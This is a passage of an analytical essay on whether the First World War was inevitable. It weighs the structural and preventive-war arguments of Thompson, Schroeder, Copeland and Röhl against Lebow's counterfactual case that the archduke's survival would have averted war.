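# Was the First World War Inevitable? Contingency, Counterfactuals and Hindsight in the Debate over 1914

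## The events of 1914 and what "inevitable" can mean

The First World War began in the summer of 1914, when a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia turned within days into a war among five of Europe's six great powers. It killed about nine million men and destroyed four empires. The July Crisis, which led to it, ran from the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo on 28 June to the declarations of war in early August. Historians and political scientists still disagree over whether a war of this kind was inevitable. Some hold that the great powers' rivalries and armaments made it only a matter of time. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that Europe would have stayed at peace if the archduke had lived. *An Improbable War?*, a 2007 volume edited by the historians Holger Afflerbach and David Stevenson, tests the idea that a general war was possible but unlikely.

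### Two alliance groups and a decade of crises

The six great powers were Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia. Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and in 1882 Italy joined them to form the Triple Alliance. France and Russia formed an alliance in 1894. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and people began to speak of a Triple Entente.

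These agreements required less than the usual picture of two armed camps suggests. Kronenbitter (2019) explains in *Alliance System 1914* that Germany had to give Austria-Hungary military help if Russia attacked it, but Austria-Hungary had to offer Germany only friendly neutrality if France attacked alone. The Franco-Russian treaty was stricter and required each partner to mobilize (call up its reserves and move its army to the frontier) as soon as any member of the Triple Alliance did. Britain had no treaty obligation to fight beside France or Russia. Kronenbitter concludes that uncertainty did more harm than rigidity, because leaders who doubted their allies were more willing to take risks to keep them.

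The powers had come near war several times in the previous decade, as Samuel Williamson recounts in 1914-1918-Online's *The Way to War*. In the First Moroccan Crisis of 1905–06, Germany challenged France's advance into Morocco, and a conference at Algeciras ended the standoff. In the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina over Serbian and Russian protests. Russia's army had not recovered from its defeat by Japan, and when Germany threatened to intervene, Russia told Serbia to give way. The Second Moroccan Crisis followed in 1911, after Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir, and ended when Germany settled for territory in the French Congo. During the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, Serbia nearly doubled its territory, and Austria-Hungary considered fighting more than once.

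### From Sarajevo to the declarations of war

Franz Ferdinand was the nephew and heir of Franz Joseph, the 83-year-old emperor of Austria-Hungary. In his last years the archduke had opposed war with Serbia. The men who killed him were young Bosnian Serb nationalists with weapons from a Serbian state arsenal. The head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the plot, although his government had not approved it.

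The assassins nearly failed. Annika Mombauer, in 1914-1918-Online's *July Crisis 1914*, describes how one of them threw a bomb that bounced off the archduke's car and exploded under the car behind. The archduke's party then agreed on a different route for the rest of the visit, but apparently nobody told the driver of the lead car. He took the original turning, the cars had to reverse, and the archduke's car stopped in front of nineteen-year-old Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife Sophie.

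In Vienna, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of the general staff, demanded war on Serbia the next day. The foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold, also thought the moment had come to settle with Serbia, but he first wanted to know what Germany would do. On 5 July an Austrian envoy put the question in Berlin. The German emperor, Wilhelm II, promised full support even if war with Russia followed, and by the next day his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had added his own assurance. Historians call this promise the "blank check".

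Fear of Russia was part of the reason. German generals, including Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, believed that Germany could still beat Russia but would not be able to for much longer. Russia was due to finish rearming in 1917. A war begun because the attacker expects to be relatively weaker later is called a preventive war. Historians disagree about how much this reasoning mattered in July. Mombauer thinks the generals' advice encouraged civilian leaders to accept the risk of a European war, whereas Williamson thinks the talk of preventive war had little influence on the crisis.

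On 7 July Austria-Hungary's ministers met and agreed to provoke a war by sending Serbia demands it would almost certainly refuse. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, objected, and by 14 July he had agreed too. The ministers then waited, partly because soldiers were away on harvest leave and partly because the French president was about to visit St Petersburg and they did not want the French and Russian leaders to plan a response in person. The ultimatum reached Belgrade at 6 p.m. on 23 July and gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. Serbia accepted nearly all of it, but Austria-Hungary still broke off relations because its envoy had orders to do so whatever the Serbs answered.

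Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, concluded from the text of the ultimatum that war was unavoidable, and on 26 July Russia began preparatory military measures. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, repeatedly proposed mediation. Wilhelm now thought the Serbian reply had removed every reason for war. Bethmann Hollweg urged restraint on Vienna, but late and weakly, while Germany's military leaders urged the Austrians to hurry. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia ordered general mobilization on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August. Because the German war plan sent the army into France through neutral Belgium, Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August.

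### Conditions, causes and counterfactuals

An event is a necessary condition of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Kronenbitter calls the blank check a necessary precondition of Austria-Hungary's policy in July, which amounts to saying that Austria-Hungary would not have acted as it did without the blank check. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had some past fact been different. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, stress that any claim that a condition was necessary implies a counterfactual. So historians who say they have no use for counterfactuals usually rely on them anyway.

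A sufficient condition guarantees the outcome. Probably no single fact about 1914 was sufficient for the war. The archduke's death certainly wasn't, since a murder leads to war only if some government decides to go to war over it. But the death might have been part of a sufficient set, together with the decision in Vienna, the German promise, Russia's refusal to abandon Serbia, and a German war plan that turned a war in the east into a war in the west. Goertz and Levy also allow for contributing causes, which belong to a sufficient set without being necessary for the outcome. French assurances to Russia may be an example, if they strengthened the resolve of a Russian government that would have backed Serbia anyway.

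Lebow (2009) writes that to say x caused y is to assume that, other things equal, y would not have occurred without x. This assumption holds for necessary conditions but fails when an event is overdetermined, meaning that two or more sets of conditions were each enough to produce it. The event would then have happened even if one set had been absent. One could therefore agree that the assassination caused the war of 1914 and still believe that Europe would have gone to war without it.

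The usual metaphor for 1914 is a powder keg and a spark. The powder represents structural causes, which are slowly changing conditions that raise or lower the chance of war. They include alliances, rivalries and armaments, such as Russia's growing army, which alarmed Berlin. The spark represents a catalyst, a particular event that sets off a war when the other conditions are present, and the standard example is the assassination of Franz Ferdinand.

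An outcome is contingent if it depended on particular events or choices that could easily have gone otherwise. *Historical contingency* (Ben-Menahem, 1997) treats this as a matter of degree, in which an outcome is more contingent and less necessary the more sensitive it is to its starting conditions. By this measure the assassination was highly contingent, since a word to the driver would probably have saved the archduke that morning. It doesn't follow that the war was equally contingent, because other events might have led to it even if he had lived. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the war depended on the driver as heavily as the murder did.

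### Three claims in one word

"Inevitable" can mean that this war had to begin in the summer of 1914. It can mean that some war between great powers had to break out within a few years, perhaps over a different dispute and among different states. Or it can mean that Europe had to suffer a war of this scale eventually, whether in 1916 or 1940.

Few scholars now claim that war was inevitable in the summer of 1914. Mombauer rejects the claim outright, pointing out that some statesmen were trying to prevent escalation until the last moment. MacMillan (2014), in *Was World War I Inevitable?*, thinks peace was still possible until very late in July. How likely war was depends on the date one considers. It may have been quite unlikely on the morning of 28 June and close to certain once Russia and Germany were both committed to mobilizing.

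Had the summer claim been true, the other two would follow from it, because the war of 1914 was a great-power war and was of that scale. The reverse does not hold. Suppose someone throws a die fifty times. No particular throw has to be a six, yet the chance of getting no six at all is about one in nine thousand. In the same way, a person can consistently say that the crisis of July 1914 could have ended peacefully and that a great-power war before 1920 was nearly certain. (Whether European crises were at all like throws of a die is another question, and a contested one.)

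An exchange between Lebow and Levy, which Goertz and Levy summarize, has this form. Lebow argues that if the assassination had not led to war in 1914, Germany would have become too weak within three years to fight Russia and France together, and the danger would have passed. Levy replies that German leaders could see this coming and would have found another pretext while they still had time. Levy's reply does not require war in August 1914, since he and Lebow disagree about whether war would have come in the following three years.

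The claim that a war was inevitable within a few years is also different from the claim that a war on this scale was inevitable. A war between Austria-Hungary and Russia in 1916 might have ended in a few months, or Britain might have stayed out of it. But one could argue that any war between modern great powers would have become enormous. Moltke's uncle, the elder Moltke, told the German parliament in 1890 that the age of limited wars between governments was over, and that a war between peoples might last seven years. If he was right, anyone who accepts that a war was inevitable within a few years would find it hard to deny that it would have been on this scale.

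People often move between these claims without noticing. A contributor to Perspectives on History (2015), the magazine of the American Historical Association, remembers a professor who dismissed the question of what would have happened if Princip had failed, because the war would have come anyway, "sooner or later". But "sooner" and "later" need different evidence. The state of the Russian army in 1914 matters a lot to the chance of war by 1917 but almost not at all to the chance of war by 1940.

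The leaders of 1914 mostly accepted the claim about a war within a few years, or something close to it. According to Mombauer, every great-power government feared that a major war was coming at some point, and this fatalism shaped what they did in July. Their belief was not simply expert evidence that war was coming, because it could also make war more likely, whether or not it was correct. Berchtold, for example, told the ministers on 7 July that a war with Russia was unavoidable in the long run and that it was better to act first.

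### Who has held what since 1914

Germany published a selection of diplomatic documents blaming Russia before Britain entered the war, and by the summer of 1915 Britain, Russia, Belgium, France and Austria-Hungary had each published their own. In 1919 a clause in the Treaty of Versailles assigned responsibility to Germany and its allies. Keiger recounts in *Thinking the Causes of World War I* that the German Foreign Ministry then set up an office to discredit that clause, which was the legal basis for reparations, and paid for much of the historical writing that spread the blame in the 1920s. This argument about guilt also affected the argument about inevitability. Blaming a government assumes that it could have acted differently, so anyone who wanted to lighten the blame had a reason to prefer impersonal causes.

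There were many explanations for the war. Lenin had argued in 1916 that competition for colonies and markets led capitalist powers into war. David Lloyd George, Britain's wartime prime minister, later wrote that the nations had "slithered over the brink". In his memoirs, *Twenty-Five Years* (1925), Grey blamed the growth of armaments and the fear it caused, which he thought had made war inevitable. The Guardian and Evening Star (1925), a New Zealand newspaper, ran its article on the book under the headline "The War Had to Be". Grey was hardly a neutral witness, since he had run British foreign policy for the nine years before the war. He also does not seem to have held this view at the time, as MacMillan quotes him as finding the international horizon calmer at the start of 1914 than it had been for years. Later events changed how convincing his thesis seemed. History News Network's *Do Arms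 Races Cause Wars?* observes that the 1930s seemed to refute it, since the trouble then was that Britain and France had failed to outarm Hitler.

In 1961 the German historian Fritz Fischer put Germany's aims back at the center of the debate, and his view dominated the next half century. Others kept looking for larger causes. The British historian Harry Hinsley proposed that every general war since 1494 had occurred during a massive shift in the distribution of power. In 2003 Richard Hamilton and Holger Herwig objected that in such explanations the result is the same whatever the decision-makers do, and they returned to the small groups of men who chose war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spread responsibility across all the capitals. Mombauer, writing after the centenary, still finds the leaders in Vienna and Berlin more responsible than the rest.

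Keiger remarks that a historian can list enough structural causes to make war look like the only possible result and still not explain why it began when it did. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, turn this into a test. The alliances, rivalries and aristocratic codes of honor had been in place for years. If they were enough to produce a war in 1914, they should also have produced one in 1905, 1909, 1911 or 1912, so anyone who thinks a great war was coming has to explain what had changed.

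## The case that a great war was coming anyway

The political scientist William Thompson points to the number of rivalries that had become entangled by 1914, and the historian Paul Schroeder to the decline of Austria-Hungary and the other powers' refusal to do anything about it. Dale Copeland, another political scientist, and John Röhl, a biographer of Wilhelm II, think that Germany's leaders had come to want a war. These explanations conflict in places and support different kinds of inevitability, though people often lump them together as the structural case.

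### Dry wood and matches

Thompson replied in 2003 to Lebow's case that the archduke's survival would have averted war. He argued mainly that catalysts, like streetcars, come along often, so removing one only delays the war. On this view, when underlying conditions make war likely, preventing one trigger does little to reduce the risk.

Thompson can hold this view and still grant that the assassination set off the war. In his chapter of Goertz and Levy's volume, he accepts that the explosion needed both a powder keg and a spark, though he doesn't argue that the two together were enough. He disagrees with Lebow about whether other events could have replaced the assassination as the spark. If many could have, it makes sense to study the powder keg, but if suitable sparks are rare, we need to understand how this one interacted with everything else.

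For Thompson, the keg consists largely of strategic rivalries, pairs of states that regard each other as threatening enemies. Five of the rivalries that existed in 1913 mattered most: Austria-Hungary's with Serbia and Russia, and Germany's with Russia, France and Britain. None was new, but they had become connected, so a change in one could make another more dangerous.

*Beginning the Great War*, a round table by Levy, Mulligan and colleagues (2014), discusses how Serbia's gains in the Balkan Wars forced Austria-Hungary to divert troops from the Russian front to the Balkan one. That left Germany more exposed to Russia, although Germany had no quarrel of its own with Serbia. Germany then enlarged its army in 1913, and France responded by lengthening military service. Russia responded with a still larger program, which alarmed Germany further.

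Thompson borrows the idea of a "system accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow to describe connections of this kind. Perrow studied failures in places such as nuclear power plants, where small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. The danger is greatest when the parts are tightly coupled, with so little slack between them that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Europe's war plans were tightly coupled to some degree. The German plan depended on beating France before the slower Russian army was ready, so a Russian mobilization over Serbia could send German troops into Belgium.

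Thompson adds two other conditions. Power had become less concentrated in the leading state, and the great powers had divided into opposing camps. He thinks these conditions, together with the rivalries, explain why the war became so large. The reasons Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia do not explain why the war eventually drew in every major power, including those outside Europe.

He also looks for evidence beyond the case of 1914, in the number and timing of militarized disputes (those in which a state threatens or uses force) among rivals from 1816 to 1913. This is the right kind of evidence for a claim about underlying conditions, since one war can't show that those conditions matter. But it could show at most that the risk of war was rising. To show that war was inevitable, one would also need to know how high the risk was and how long it would have stayed at that level.

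Suppose, for illustration, that one dangerous crisis arises each year and that each has a one in ten chance of becoming a great-power war. The chance of at least one such war in five years is then about 41 percent. If each crisis has a three in ten chance, it rises to about 83 percent. A 41 percent chance would have justified alarm in 1914, but hardly the word "inevitable". The streetcar argument therefore holds only if catalysts are frequent, each has a high chance of leading to war, and both conditions persist.

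The rivalries would not necessarily have persisted. Britain had been France's and Russia's rival for most of the nineteenth century, yet it settled its main disputes with both within three years. If rivalries can end that quickly, and luck had prevented war in 1914, the peace might have lasted. There is also some doubt about how closely the prewar crises were connected. Thomas Otte, a diplomatic historian who took part in the exchange with Levy and colleagues, objects to the picture of these crises as a series that left unexploded shells lying around Europe. He points out that the Moroccan crises grew out of the scramble for Africa and that the powers settled them as colonial disputes.

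Hinsley, the British historian who linked general wars to shifts in power, made a bolder claim than Thompson's. He thought that if Sarajevo had not led to a great war, another crisis would have brought essentially the same war within a few years. Hinsley would need to show that the next crisis would have ended in war and that roughly the same alliances would have fought each other. A shift in power might explain why some state wanted to fight, but it would not show whether Britain would have joined a war that did not involve Belgium.

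Thompson is more cautious. He writes that he doesn't know how to assess fully the claim that there would have been no global war without this particular catalyst, and that a single case cannot settle whether sparks are rare or substitutable. He is not mainly trying to explain why war broke out in the late summer of 1914, and his argument doesn't support the claim that it had to come then. It gives more support to the claim that a war on this scale was likely eventually, since that claim depends on the size of the keg rather than the date.

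### Why nobody relieved Austria-Hungary

Schroeder also calls the war unavoidable, but he argues in his chapter for Goertz and Levy that most of the famous quarrels could not have started a general war, alone or in combination. Nobody intended to fight over Alsace-Lorraine, colonial trade or the Anglo-German naval race. Only Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary contemplated starting a general war. Russia would fight to keep other powers from controlling the Turkish Straits, or to avoid another humiliation in the Balkans like that of 1909. Germany would fight rather than let its army become decisively inferior or lose its last useful ally. Austria-Hungary would fight rather than lose any more of its standing as a great power, especially at Serbia's hands.

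If this is right, a random crisis would usually have passed without war. War required a crisis that raised these few fears, and Schroeder thinks Austria-Hungary's decline was bound to produce one.

By the end of the Balkan Wars, Austria-Hungary had no reliable partner left in the only region where it still counted as a great power. Bulgaria, which Vienna had hoped would check Serbia, had lost badly. Romania was drifting away from its alliance with Vienna, and Italy, though an ally, claimed Austrian territory. The army was falling behind in an arms race that the empire couldn't afford, partly because parliaments in both halves of the monarchy limited military spending. Serbian nationalists wanted the lands where the empire's South Slavs lived, and some were willing to use terrorism to get them.

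Schroeder denies that the empire could have saved itself by reform. Austria did reform between 1867 and 1914, and it respected civil rights and had a growing economy. But greater freedom also gave its nationalities more opportunity to compete with one another, which made it harder to raise taxes for the army or agree on a foreign policy. Better treatment of its minorities wouldn't have satisfied its neighbors either. Russia's government, for instance, didn't want the empire's Ukrainians to be happier under Austrian rule, because it worried that Ukrainian nationalism would spread across the border into Russia.

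So relief had to come from outside, and Schroeder thinks the usual advice to Germany and Austria-Hungary was contradictory. Historians often suggest that Germany could have made itself safer by showing more restraint. But to Russia and Britain, German restraint meant holding Austria-Hungary back in the Balkans. Germany did this from 1910 to 1913, which helped keep the peace and improved its relations with both countries, but also weakened Austria-Hungary's position and drove its leaders toward despair. A stronger Austria-Hungary wouldn't have reassured the Entente powers either, because they treated it as an extension of Germany.

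Schroeder's chapter in *An Improbable War?*, "Stealing Horses to Great Applause", examines Austria-Hungary's decision in 1914 from the standpoint of the whole international system. The title comes from the proverb that one man may steal a horse while another may not look over the hedge. Other powers' gambles had often paid off, or at least done them no lasting harm. Italy attacked the Ottoman Empire in 1911 and gained territory. Japan launched a preventive war against Russia in 1904 and won, while Russia survived its defeat and was soon expanding its influence in Persia. But Austria-Hungary's one large gain, the annexation of Bosnia, left it less secure.

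None of this yet makes war unavoidable, since governments had dealt with declining states before. Schroeder emphasizes the Concert of Europe, the nineteenth-century practice by which the great powers settled dangerous questions together. The powers had more than once forced Greece and other Balkan states to stop campaigns against the Ottoman Empire. Austria and Russia, though constant rivals, had not fought each other since 1740 except in two half-hearted campaigns that Napoleon dragged them into. Schroeder suggests that after Sarajevo the powers could have asked Austria-Hungary to let them handle its grievance, then investigated the murder and imposed penalties on Serbia if necessary.

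For nearly a month after the assassination, he writes, the powers took no joint action to prepare for its consequences, although Austria-Hungary and Serbia had come close to war at least four times in five years. He thinks that peaceful measures were available but had become "unthinkable", because leaders by then regarded collective help for a rival's ally as foolish. A French or British minister who proposed it would have risked his career at home and expected other governments to cheat him.

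He answers Lebow in the same way. He accepts that chance played a large part in causing the crisis, and that there would have been no war then without the Austro-German move against Serbia. But he compares Europe to an old car with bad brakes on a steep mountain road that has no guard rail. The driver can avoid a crash by making a long series of careful decisions, but if nobody in the car is inclined to make them, it doesn't help much that one bend could have gone better. On this view, if the archduke had survived, the occasion and timing of the war would have changed, but not the beliefs that made it hard to avoid.

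Schroeder's argument is weakest where he calls a collective solution "unthinkable". His main evidence is that nobody tried one, but there could be other reasons for that. For most of July 1914, the other governments didn't know what Vienna was preparing. When they found out, Grey proposed mediation several times, so he could plainly imagine joint action. Schroeder could reply that Grey wanted to stop a crisis, whereas the problem was to make Austria-Hungary secure. That distinction is fair, but it leaves him with the narrower claim that no one would make a sacrifice for Austria-Hungary, even though they might still cooperate to avoid a war.

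Some of Schroeder's own evidence supports the same conclusion. In the winter of 1913–14, Russia objected to the role of a German general, Otto Liman von Sanders, in Constantinople, and Germany and the Ottoman Empire gave way under a face-saving formula. Schroeder cites this as proof that the old diplomacy still worked where governments seriously tried it. It is hard to see why a method that worked in January should have become impossible by July, unless the powers were willing to protect Russia's interests but not Austria-Hungary's. Perhaps they were, but then the obstacle was a preference, which can change faster than a political culture.

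Lebow's argument depends on what Vienna would have done had the archduke lived. A foreign ministry memorandum drafted in June 1914, before the assassination, recommended that Germany and Austria-Hungary together press Romania to commit itself publicly to their alliance. Officials rewrote this diplomatic plan as a case against Serbia only after the murder. Schroeder thinks that the original plan would not have solved the empire's problem and was almost as likely to lead to a general crisis. If he is right, he has an answer to Lebow. But he is making a judgment about a crisis that never happened, and he would have to make another to conclude that it would have led to war.

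Schroeder's case for war in the summer of 1914 thus begins only after the shots at Sarajevo. It depends on no government then being willing to satisfy Austria-Hungary peacefully. To show that war was inevitable within a few years, he must also show that the empire would have kept declining and that its leaders would have gambled again even if the heir had not been murdered. The scale of the war is a separate question. Schroeder compares the powers to five trains, three of them on a possible collision course and the other two, Britain and France, so close that any accident would involve them. At the end of July, even the British cabinet did not know how close Britain was to being drawn in.

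### A war that Germany chose

Schroeder argues in *Prudence vs Recklessness* (2025), an extract from a posthumous collection, that the real debate is over who or what was behind the crisis, since scholars broadly agree on who began it. He attributes it to beliefs that every great power shared, while Copeland and Röhl attribute it to a small number of men in Berlin.

The case begins with the growth of Russia's army, which the "Great Programme" would have enlarged by 40 percent, and its officer corps by 29 percent, by 1917. Levy calls the rise of Russian military power the most fundamental structural change of the prewar decade. New railways in Poland were also shortening the time Russia needed to mobilize, which threatened the German plan to defeat France first. German leaders doubted they could win the arms race, partly because of the cost. When the war ministry rejected Moltke's request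 to expand the German army further, he concluded that war was the only option left.

*The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) quotes former chancellor Bethmann Hollweg admitting in February 1918, after he had left office, "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war." He explained that an attack had seemed likelier to become inevitable later. His memory may have been selective by then, but the admission would have been odd to invent, since it did his reputation no good.

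Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that major wars usually begin when a state with great military superiority believes that it faces a deep and irreversible decline, and it treats Germany as one such case. Germany had a superb army in 1914, but neighboring Russia had more than twice its population and was industrializing quickly. Copeland thinks that German leaders wanted a major war in July and worked to make Russia look like the aggressor. He even reads Bethmann Hollweg's late appeals to Vienna for restraint as an attempt to shift the blame.

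Levy reads the same appeals differently. He thinks Bethmann Hollweg preferred a local war, would tolerate a continental one, and badly wanted to avoid war with Britain. After learning on the evening of 29 July that Britain would fight if Germany attacked France, the chancellor tried to restrain Austria-Hungary and even threatened to abandon it. If Copeland is right, these telegrams were for show. Levy's account implies that Germany was reckless about the risk of a great war but would have backed away from this one if the British warning had come early enough.

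Röhl finds the same German willingness to fight a year and a half earlier. In November 1912, during the First Balkan War, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary if a conflict with Serbia brought in Russia. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, Röhl dates a German decision for war to between 9 and 22 November. On 28 November Bethmann Hollweg told the prime ministers of the south German states that if Austria-Hungary had to fight for its position as a great power, whatever the cause, Germany must stand beside it. Röhl found the record of this speech in the archives weeks before his exchange with Levy and colleagues.

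On 3 December Lord Haldane, speaking for Grey, warned the German ambassador that Britain could not tolerate the crushing of France. Five days later Wilhelm summoned his senior generals and admirals to a meeting historians call the "war council". Moltke wanted war, "the sooner the better". Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy office, asked for an 18-month delay. In Röhl's account, those present decided to postpone any general conflict until Germany had enlarged its army and widened the canal between the North Sea and the Baltic for its biggest battleships. Germany withdrew its support, and on 11 December Austria-Hungary gave up its plan to attack Serbia.

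Fritz Fischer took this meeting as the moment when Germany set a date for war. Röhl, who found the evidence for it, sees the meeting instead as a panicky retreat from a decision Germany had already made. But he believes that the thinking behind the decision hardly changed afterward, and that in July 1914 the same men carried out a "carefully-laid" plan. As evidence he cites Wilhelm's assurance to Berchtold in October 1913 that he was ready to draw the sword whenever Austria-Hungary needed it. He also notes that a battleship passed through the widened canal on 25 July 1914, and asks whether this was a coincidence.

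Otte thinks it was a mistake to look for a plan at all. Bethmann Hollweg didn't attend the war council and mocked it, and no systematic preparation for war followed. Germany also didn't coordinate its policy with Austria-Hungary, which any such plan would have required. In Otte's view, the Germans miscalculated in 1914 because they had no plan of action.

Röhl answers part of this well. The chancellor who mocked the meeting had himself pressed for support of Austria-Hungary that November, before the emperor agreed to it. Historians have also stressed Admiral Georg von Müller's diary entry that the meeting achieved "almost nothing". But the editor of the published diary cut the next passage, in which Müller complained that Moltke had failed to propose an ultimatum to Russia or France that would start the war.

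So there is strong evidence that German leaders were ready to fight, but much weaker evidence that they had a plan in July 1914. By Otte's account, Wilhelm began his meeting with the Austrian ambassador on 5 July by warning of European complications, and offered full support only after lunch. If he had been carrying out a long-prepared plan, he shouldn't have needed persuading. Germany then let Austria-Hungary set the pace, and the Austrians didn't deliver their ultimatum until 23 July, although Berlin had wanted it quickly.

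A government can want a war without planning one. On 12 May 1914, Moltke and Conrad agreed that conditions were still favorable and that they should not hesitate if a suitable occasion arose, but also that the civilian leaders could not yet be won over. The two generals seem to me to have been hoping for an opportunity rather than following a timetable, which makes the argument from German intent partly dependent on the streetcar argument. Generals who are waiting for an occasion need one to come along, unless they are willing to manufacture a pretext and can get their government and their ally to go along with it.

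Russia's growth gave Germany a reason to fight, but someone still had to decide to act on it. Schroeder points out that Germany had passed up better chances to fight, including one in 1904–05, when Russia was losing to Japan. By Röhl's own account, a British warning, given in a conversation in London, helped to stop a European war in December 1912. An earlier and clearer warning might have done so again. Röhl calls it a great mystery that the same German leaders could believe in 1914 that Britain would stand aside.

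The argument from intent is therefore stronger as an explanation of why war was likely than as proof that it was inevitable. To prove that war was inevitable in the summer of 1914, Copeland and Röhl need to show that Berlin was set on using the crisis for war and that no offer or threat would have changed its mind. To prove that war was inevitable within a few years, they need to show that this determination would have lasted, that Austria-Hungary would still have been willing to fight, and that Britain would still have failed to deter Germany. Their argument gives the least support to the claim that a war of this scale had to come eventually, because a preventive war makes sense only until the rival has grown too strong.

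Germany may not have been alone in thinking this way. In an essay reviewed by H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but finds numerous parallels in the thinking of Russian and French leaders. He argues that this weakens the claim that Germany was primarily responsible. If leaders in several capitals thought that a later war would be worse for them, a change of mind in Berlin might not have been enough to keep the peace.

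## Lebow's case that the archduke's survival would have averted war

Lebow agrees that Europe in 1914 was prone to conflict and that many, perhaps most, of the causes other scholars have proposed were real. But he thinks those causes only made war possible. For war to break out, several of them had to become acute at about the same time, and then something had to persuade leaders in Vienna and Berlin to take a risk they had refused before. The murder at Sarajevo did this, and Lebow thinks it extremely unlikely that any other event would have.

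Lebow first published the argument in an article, *Contingency, Catalysts, and International System Change* (2000), and a later version appeared as a chapter in Goertz and Levy's volume. The chapter on 1914 in *Forbidden Fruit* (2010), his book on counterfactual method, is titled "Franz Ferdinand found alive: World War I unnecessary". In *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!* (2014), he makes the case again and then imagines the century that might have followed.

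Lebow tests how contingent the war was with minimal-rewrite counterfactuals, which change one small, easily altered fact and leave the rest of history as it was. The archduke's survival at Sarajevo qualifies because a dozen small things could have brought it about, but removing Germany's border with Russia would be too large a change.

### Three chains that met in 1914

Lebow traces the war to three chains of causation, centered on Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg.

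The German chain was a security dilemma, a situation in which a state's efforts to protect itself alarm its neighbors and leave it no safer. Germany lay between France and Russia, and its own earlier policies had encouraged them to ally. Its generals planned to defeat them one at a time but believed Russia's new railways and growing army would soon make this impossible.

The Austrian chain of events involved conflict in the Balkans. In September 1911 Italy occupied Tripoli, in what is now Libya, starting a war with the Ottoman Empire. Serbia, Bulgaria and Greece took the opportunity to attack the Ottomans too, and to almost everyone's surprise they nearly drove them out of Europe. With Russian backing, the enlarged Serbia then tried to organize an alliance against Austria-Hungary and stir up unrest inside the empire.

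Russia's leaders feared another humiliation after the defeat by Japan and the retreat over Bosnia. The country had had a revolution in 1905, its middle classes were increasingly alienated and the revolutionary movement was strong, so another retreat might have done damage at home as well as abroad.

Lebow thinks each chain led to a "gestalt shift", a term he borrows from psychology for a sudden change in how someone sees a whole situation. Russia's came after 1909, when its leaders resolved not to back down again. In 1914 Franz Joseph and Berchtold came to see no alternative to attacking Serbia. Bethmann Hollweg, who had worried about Russia for years without being willing to fight, now accepted the risk of war in the hope of a diplomatic triumph that might break up the Franco-Russian alliance. The Serbs and Russians didn't know that the Austrians and Germans had changed their minds. The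 Germans hadn't understood the change in Russia's leaders and expected them to give way as they had in 1909.

None of these shifts would have been enough alone. Russia's resolve to defend Serbia didn't matter unless someone attacked Serbia. Austria-Hungary considered attacking in December 1912, in the spring of 1913 and that October, and decided against it each time. Moltke had wanted a war for years, but the civilian leaders kept refusing.

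Lebow uses a house fire to explain how such causes combine. Someone leaves a lighted candle on a window sill during the holidays. The window has warped, and a draft blows the curtain into the flame. The smoke alarm would have called the fire department, but its battery is dead, and the owners are out. If any one of these facts had been different, the house would have survived. Lebow calls such an outcome highly contingent. He contrasts it with outcomes that many separate paths lead to, such as death, which even a good diet cannot prevent.

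He also calls the meeting of the three chains "nonlinear". In an interview with Rorotoko, he explains that he means the causes had a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects. The effect of one cause often depended on the state of another. France helped to pay for Russia's railways because French leaders thought that Germany would become more cautious as a two-front war became more dangerous. But the German generals' plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly, so the railways gave them a reason to fight soon. Russia's mobilization in July similarly made a German attack more likely.

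Lebow also uses the word because the governments changed their view of the situation as they dealt with one another. Game theorists usually assume that players learn about each other's preferences and come to agree on what game they are playing. According to Lebow, the players in July 1914 didn't know that they were playing different games.

Lebow considers the timing of these changes a matter of luck. If the Austrian and German shifts had come even two years apart, he writes, either Austria would have been less intent on destroying Serbia or Germany would have been less willing to encourage it. If Italy had stayed out of Tripoli, as many Italians wanted, the Balkan Wars would not have happened when they did, and Serbia would have become a threat later or not at all.

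This part of the argument is less secure than it looks, because Lebow says that Sarajevo was the catalyst for the shifts in both Vienna and Berlin. If one event caused both shifts, their timing was no coincidence. The chains of causes were not fully separate either, since Lebow himself points out that Germany was willing to risk war partly because it feared Austria-Hungary's decline. He has a better case for calling it a coincidence that both countries' troubles had become serious by the summer of 1914. Russia's industrial growth and the collapse of Ottoman power in Europe had largely different causes, and there was no particular reason for them to reach a critical point in the same few years.

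Lebow also argues that each chain could have gone differently at an earlier stage. Bismarck might have talked Wilhelm I out of taking Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871, and a more careful foreign minister in Vienna might not have annexed Bosnia in 1908. Some of these counterfactuals are hardly minimal rewrites, since better German management of Russia, for example, would have required different decisions over many years. They show that the alliances of 1914 were not inevitable in 1871, but one could accept this and still think war had become very likely by 1914.

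### What the murder changed

Lebow begins his answer to the streetcar argument with the metaphor's origin. In February 1965 the Vietcong attacked an American barracks at Pleiku in South Vietnam, and the US national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memorandum recommending sustained bombing of the North. Bundy later acknowledged that he had thought of Pleikus as streetcars. He wanted a pretext for escalation and could count on the Vietcong to supply one.

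Bundy already knew what he wanted to do. Lebow distinguishes this from cases in which the catalyst changes what leaders want by making inaction seem more damaging than before. He regards Sarajevo as perhaps the clearest such case. His chapter for Goertz and Levy lists six effects of the murder, all of which he thinks were probably necessary for the decisions that led to war.

One was that Austria-Hungary's leaders saw the murder as a political challenge that they had to answer with force. In June 1914, before the murder, Berchtold was starting a diplomatic offensive in the Balkans, and nobody was talking of war. Afterwards, officials in the foreign ministry and the army argued that a weak response would ruin the empire's standing as a great power and encourage its enemies at home and abroad.

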